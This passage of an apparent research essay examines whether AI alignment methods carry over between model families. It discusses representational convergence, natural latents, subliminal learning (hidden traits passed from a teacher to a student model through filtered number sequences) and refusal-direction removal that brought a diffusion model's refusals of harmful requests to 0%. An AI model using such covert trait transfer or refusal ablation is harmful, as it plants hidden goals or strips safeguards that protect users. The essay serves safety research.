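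The prediction would also have to cover side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2. Stronger steering generally brought out the intended concept more but did more damage to the model's other abilities. No activation-steering method at either size had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. Someone relying on a rule that predicts only whether steering will work would therefore use steering too often.

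### Separating the causes

Even a good predictor may not explain why models differ. Released models differ in size, architecture, pretraining text and later training all at once, so a correlation with one of these could be due to another. Domingues and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. They cite another paper titled *Position*, in which Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study how training produces a behaviour instead of only examining and patching finished models.

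Biderman and colleagues call for experiments that vary the training conditions and repeat runs with different random seeds. They argue that prediction is possible because developers can forecast pretraining loss reasonably well from a model's size and computing budget. They also describe research in which models near the threshold of learning a general rule fell into distinct groups depending on the seed. Something similar may have happened to the three models that Schreiber and Goldstein found misaligned with one seed but not the other.

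Comparing pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions is a little closer to a controlled experiment, because size and architecture stay the same. Schreiber and Goldstein's data include three such pairs, although they did not design the study for this purpose. The fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average gap of 3.74 points, compared with 1.82 for the pretrained version. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, the fine-tuned version had the smaller gap, 0.27 compared with 0.67. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models both had gaps close to zero. If the later stages of training affect susceptibility, they do not change it in the same direction in every family. Those stages also involve many choices, and we cannot tell from these pairs which of them matter.

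*Safety Pretraining* (2025) comes closest to a properly controlled study. It describes models trained from the start with safety measures added to the pretraining data step by step. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics, which can weaken safety training. After that, attacks got harmful answers 20.0% of the time when all the measures were in place, the lowest rate in the comparison. Removing unsafe text without any other measure made the models less safe, apparently because they had never learned how to respond to it.

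This shows that pretraining data can cause differences in how well safety survives later fine-tuning. But each step built on the previous ones, so a measure might have a different effect if it came earlier or were used alone. The experiment was about resistance to attacks, so it also does not show whether the same data would change how a model responds to DPO or steering.

A fuller experiment would test every combination of two model sizes, two architectures and two sets of pretraining data. That makes eight kinds of model, and three seeds for each would require 24 pretraining runs. Every model would then receive the same harmful fine-tuning and the same set of alignment methods. Comparing models that differ in only one factor would show that factor's effect, and comparing all the combinations would show whether the factors interact, for example whether size matters only in mixture-of-experts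 models.

Pretraining Olmo 3 took about 47 days, so 24 runs at that scale, one after another, would take more than three years. Small models would need much less compute, but training on insecure code rarely misaligns them. Reckless medical advice would be better training data, since it misaligned even the 4-billion-parameter model in Schreiber and Goldstein's study.

If size, architecture and data explained most of the variation, a developer could choose a method from the training recipe alone. If random seeds explained most of it, the recipe would be of little use, because two models built from the same recipe would need different treatment. A procedure could still work, but it would have to measure each finished model, as Braun's diagnostic does. Developers would have to try each method on each model only if neither the recipe nor any such measurement predicted the differences.

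## Whether what today's models share will hold for other systems

A method that works on every current model might still fail on the next one. How likely that is depends on why current models resemble one another. They might be alike because any capable learner has to develop certain internal structures, or because developers use similar designs, train on much of the same web text and often train one model on another's output.

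Animals can share a trait because their environments favour it or because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, which suggests that the physics of light favours that design. Bats and whales have the same forelimb bones because they inherited them. We might therefore expect an unrelated animal that lives in daylight to have similar eyes, but not the same forelimb bones.

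### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for necessity. It proposes that neural networks with different data and objectives are converging on the same statistical model of reality. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog both come from the same event, so a network that learns only from images and one that learns only from text might come to organise such events in the same way.

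They gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer internal structures work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to find the best structure, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which narrows the range further. They also showed mathematically that, in an idealised world where each observation corresponds to exactly one event, certain learners would arrive at the same measure of similarity from images as from text.

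Because the numbers in two models' activations do not correspond, Huh and colleagues measured convergence by comparing neighbourhoods. They gave both models the same n items and found each item's k nearest neighbours in each model. The score for item i is

s_i = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the item's neighbours in models A and B. If three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are also neighbours of its caption, the score is 0.3. Averaged over all items, unrelated models would score about k/n.

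On 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models agreed more with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the agreement score reached only 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also recognised that some of the agreement might come from how models are built, since researchers tend to aim for human-like systems and to choose designs that suit the available hardware. They limited their argument to systems trained for many tasks, because a narrow system might do well with shortcuts.

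### Later tests of convergence

Some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of items in two models. Even unrelated models get a positive CKA score, and the score rises when their activations have more dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. Both effects can make larger models seem to converge when they have not.

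The team corrected for this by shuffling the items in one model, so that images no longer matched their captions, and recalculating the score many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

A raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20 if τ is 0.25, and 0 if τ is 0.40. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration cut the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

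Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 items, a car's nearest neighbour may be a different kind of vehicle because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million items, and the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but the two models' neighbours now differed in detail. The vision model might match a car to others in the same pose, while the language model matched its caption to captions about the same make. Longer captions narrowed the gap between text and images, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

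Language models agree with one another much more closely. When Koepke and colleagues gave six of them captions for images in the same category, the models' similarity rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. Both explanations predict this. The necessity explanation also predicts close agreement between text and image models, but the evidence for that is weaker.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, directly tested what makes models alike by training pairs of small models. Pairs that shared more training data were generally more alike. In another experiment, both models saw the same images but could be trained to label different features, such as the shape or the digit in each image. The models were more alike when their labels covered more of the same features. The data result supports the ancestry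 explanation, and the task result fits the idea that shared demands produce shared structure. Both models in each pair had the same architecture, so the experiments do not show what would happen with a new design.

Convergence also seems weakest in the layers that matter most for behaviour. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first tell whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity between models (measured by CKA) was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Untrained networks with random parameters were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the networks' design and not from learning about the world.

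Usama and Chang used uncalibrated CKA, so the absolute values are unreliable. The length of the activation vectors cannot easily explain the fall from 0.875 to 0.274, though, because it is usually the same in every layer of a model. The result fits Frank's finding that four models all recognised politically sensitive questions but responded to them differently. A method for detecting what a request is about may carry over to new systems better than one for controlling the response.

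*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that different measures test for different kinds of similarity, and that training determines which kinds separately trained models reliably share. If so, a new training procedure could produce models that lack a similarity all current models share.

### Natural abstractions and human values

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about the world as well as about networks. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) suggested that most high-level human concepts correspond to parts of the world whose effects on distant things can be predicted from a simple summary. For example, to predict how a hot stone will warm a room, we need its temperature and a few other quantities, not the position of every atom. If the hypothesis is true, many kinds of learning system will form roughly the same concepts as people, because prediction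 requires those concepts.

This would make it much easier to locate human values in an unfamiliar system. People mostly care about high-level things, such as other people and their health, not particular arrangements of atoms. A system that predicted the world well would already have concepts of these things. Developers could search for the concepts and direct the system's goals towards them, using the same procedure for every system even if the concepts were in a different place each time. If the hypothesis is false, developers might face an AI that reasons in concepts alien to people, which is the case that worries Christiano.

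Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different internal variables to explain how the parts are related. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)
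- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it in either of two distant regions, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

If Λ is a natural latent, any variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation must determine Λ, because that variable must capture everything the two parts have in common, including Λ. Conversely, Alice's concept is guaranteed to translate only if each part determines it, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable. Wentworth and Lorell proved that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

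Some useful concepts fail the test. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias explains why the flips tend to match, but one flip gives little information about it, so Bob isn't guaranteed to have a concept of bias. If X₁ and X₂ are instead batches of 1,000 flips, each batch gives a good estimate of the bias, which is then nearly a natural latent.

Human values might fail in a similar way. If the conduct of two communities suggests different ideas of fairness, neither community alone determines a single shared concept. Wentworth is less sure that human values are natural abstractions than that the things people value are. The theorem guarantees only that Bob's variable contains the information, not that the information is easy to extract, let alone that it lies along a single direction. Having a concept also doesn't make a system act on it; lying skilfully,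 for example, requires a good understanding of honesty.

### Traits that pass between related models

The clearest evidence that a model's ancestry matters comes from subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the animal, they fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, and the student acquired the preference. This generally worked only when teacher and student started from the same model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the basic effect in Qwen2.5-7B, though its size differed for some animals.

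A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Let θ₀ be the starting parameters and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's, with Δ small. If the student also starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step to match the teacher's outputs, using squared error, the step is approximately

step = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate and J records how each output changes with each parameter. The step's overlap with the teacher's change is Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. Copying the teacher therefore never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. In a model with a different starting point, the same parameter may have another role, so the calculation gives no such assurance.

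In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A student trained only on random noise inherited its teacher's ability if the two had the same initial parameters. When they varied how much of the starting point the networks shared, the student's accuracy closely followed its internal similarity to the teacher (r = 0.98).

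Results for language models from different families are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo in either direction for any of three animals. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found weak transfer from Qwen to Llama with a larger dataset of one million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that preferred cats. After training on these sequences, a Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. Llama had never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training, so some of the preference did transfer.

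In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated several kinds of ancestry using small Pythia models whose initial parameters and order of pretraining data could each be the same or different. For each combination, they counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control student and measured how much the preference had risen in those students.

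| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these rates were well above chance, so a shared starting point is not necessary for the effect, though it makes the effect much stronger in Pythia. In OLMo models, sharing initial parameters gave no advantage over sharing the pretraining data. The advantage of using the same model also became inconsistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token instead of from its text. With that method, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

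Separately trained models can have enough in common for one to pass a trait to another. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) traces one form of transfer to the geometry of the models' output vectors for tokens, which becomes similar even when models start from different parameters. A student model that shared only a vocabulary with its teacher could still acquire the trait. This is some evidence of convergence, but all the models were trained on human text.

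Subliminal learning makes it harder to count how many models independently share a mechanism. Fine-tuned copies of one model, such as those used to find the "convergent" misalignment direction, are not independent evidence. Models from different companies may not be fully independent either, because developers often train models on other models' outputs.

### A refusal direction in diffusion models

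A stronger test of whether the mechanism is necessary would look for it in a different kind of system. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions in masked diffusion models, which do not write from left to right. Such a model starts with an answer made of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank.

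The team used much the same method that Arditi and colleagues had used on ordinary chat models, and it worked. In LLaDA-8B, removing the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 0%. Removing the direction found in English also cut refusals in Chinese from 97% to 1%, and the Chinese direction worked similarly well in English.

Shnaidman and colleagues then applied LLaDA's direction to Llama-3-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model, and found no measurable change in refusals or safety. They concluded that the way models represent safety depends on their architecture. One pair of models is not enough to show this. Refusal directions also have to be translated from one model's internal representations to another's, even between ordinary chat models, and they did not do this. To attribute the failure to architecture, they would need to show that a direction from another left-to-right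 model works better in Llama, or that LLaDA's direction still fails after translation.

The study is better evidence for a shared procedure than against a shared mechanism. The vector did not transfer, but the procedure for finding one worked on a new kind of model. In diffusion models, the team could also extract a useful direction from tokens that come before the user's request. This is not possible in a left-to-right model, where those tokens carry no information about what follows. LLaDA is still a transformer and still learned from human text, so this result is weak evidence that the procedure would work on a system with neither property.

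### What success in a few families can show

Suppose a method succeeds in every one of n model families. If it would fail in a share p of all families, and the tested families are independent random draws, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Early stopping found a safe copy for every misaligned run on insecure code in three model families, which puts the 95% upper bound on the share of families where the method fails at 63%. Da Silva and colleagues tested steering in fourteen families, where the bound would be 19% even if every family had responded. Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 families with no failures.

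Real families are not independent, so these bounds are too optimistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes even when their developers and architectures differ, and that more accurate models share more errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

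A standard formula converts n correlated measurements into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports r = 0.591 for different models' errors in rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 estimates worth about 1.65 independent ones. Nobody has measured r for the success of alignment methods, and the formula is about the precision of averages, so using it here gives only a rough guide. The table shows the upper bound on the failure share when every tested family succeeds.

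| Families tested | Independent | r = 0.1 | r = 0.591 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 70% | 89% |
| 14 | 19% | 39% | 84% |
| 59 | 5% | 29% | 83% |

When model families are correlated, testing more of the same kind soon does little to lower the bound. At r = 0.1, n_eff cannot exceed 10, so the bound stays above 25% however many families researchers test. Testing less similar families would lower it more.

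The same arithmetic limits claims that a method cannot work. A method that fails in all three families tested might still succeed in up to 63% of families. Testing the claim that no universal method exists requires a sample of methods rather than families. DoLa, function vectors, DPO and guidance from another model all had uneven results. If we treat them as four independent draws, these results alone are consistent with up to 53% of methods being universal. Hardly anyone would believe a figure that high, but because of what else is known about the methods, not because of four failures. Methods are not random draws either, since researchers tend to try variations on what already exists.

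These bounds apply only to families like those in the sample, so even many successes on transformers trained on web text set no statistical limit on failures in a system with a different design. Even a modest change in design can matter, as Qwen3.8-27B's hybrid architecture may have in EMERGE. To expect a method to work on a new kind of system, we need a reason to think that the system will have whatever the method relies on. A proof like Wentworth and Lorell's could give us that reason for some concepts, if the system meets the proof's conditions. Otherwise, the best evidence would come from models that differ as much as possible in architecture and training data, and that were not trained on one another's outputs.
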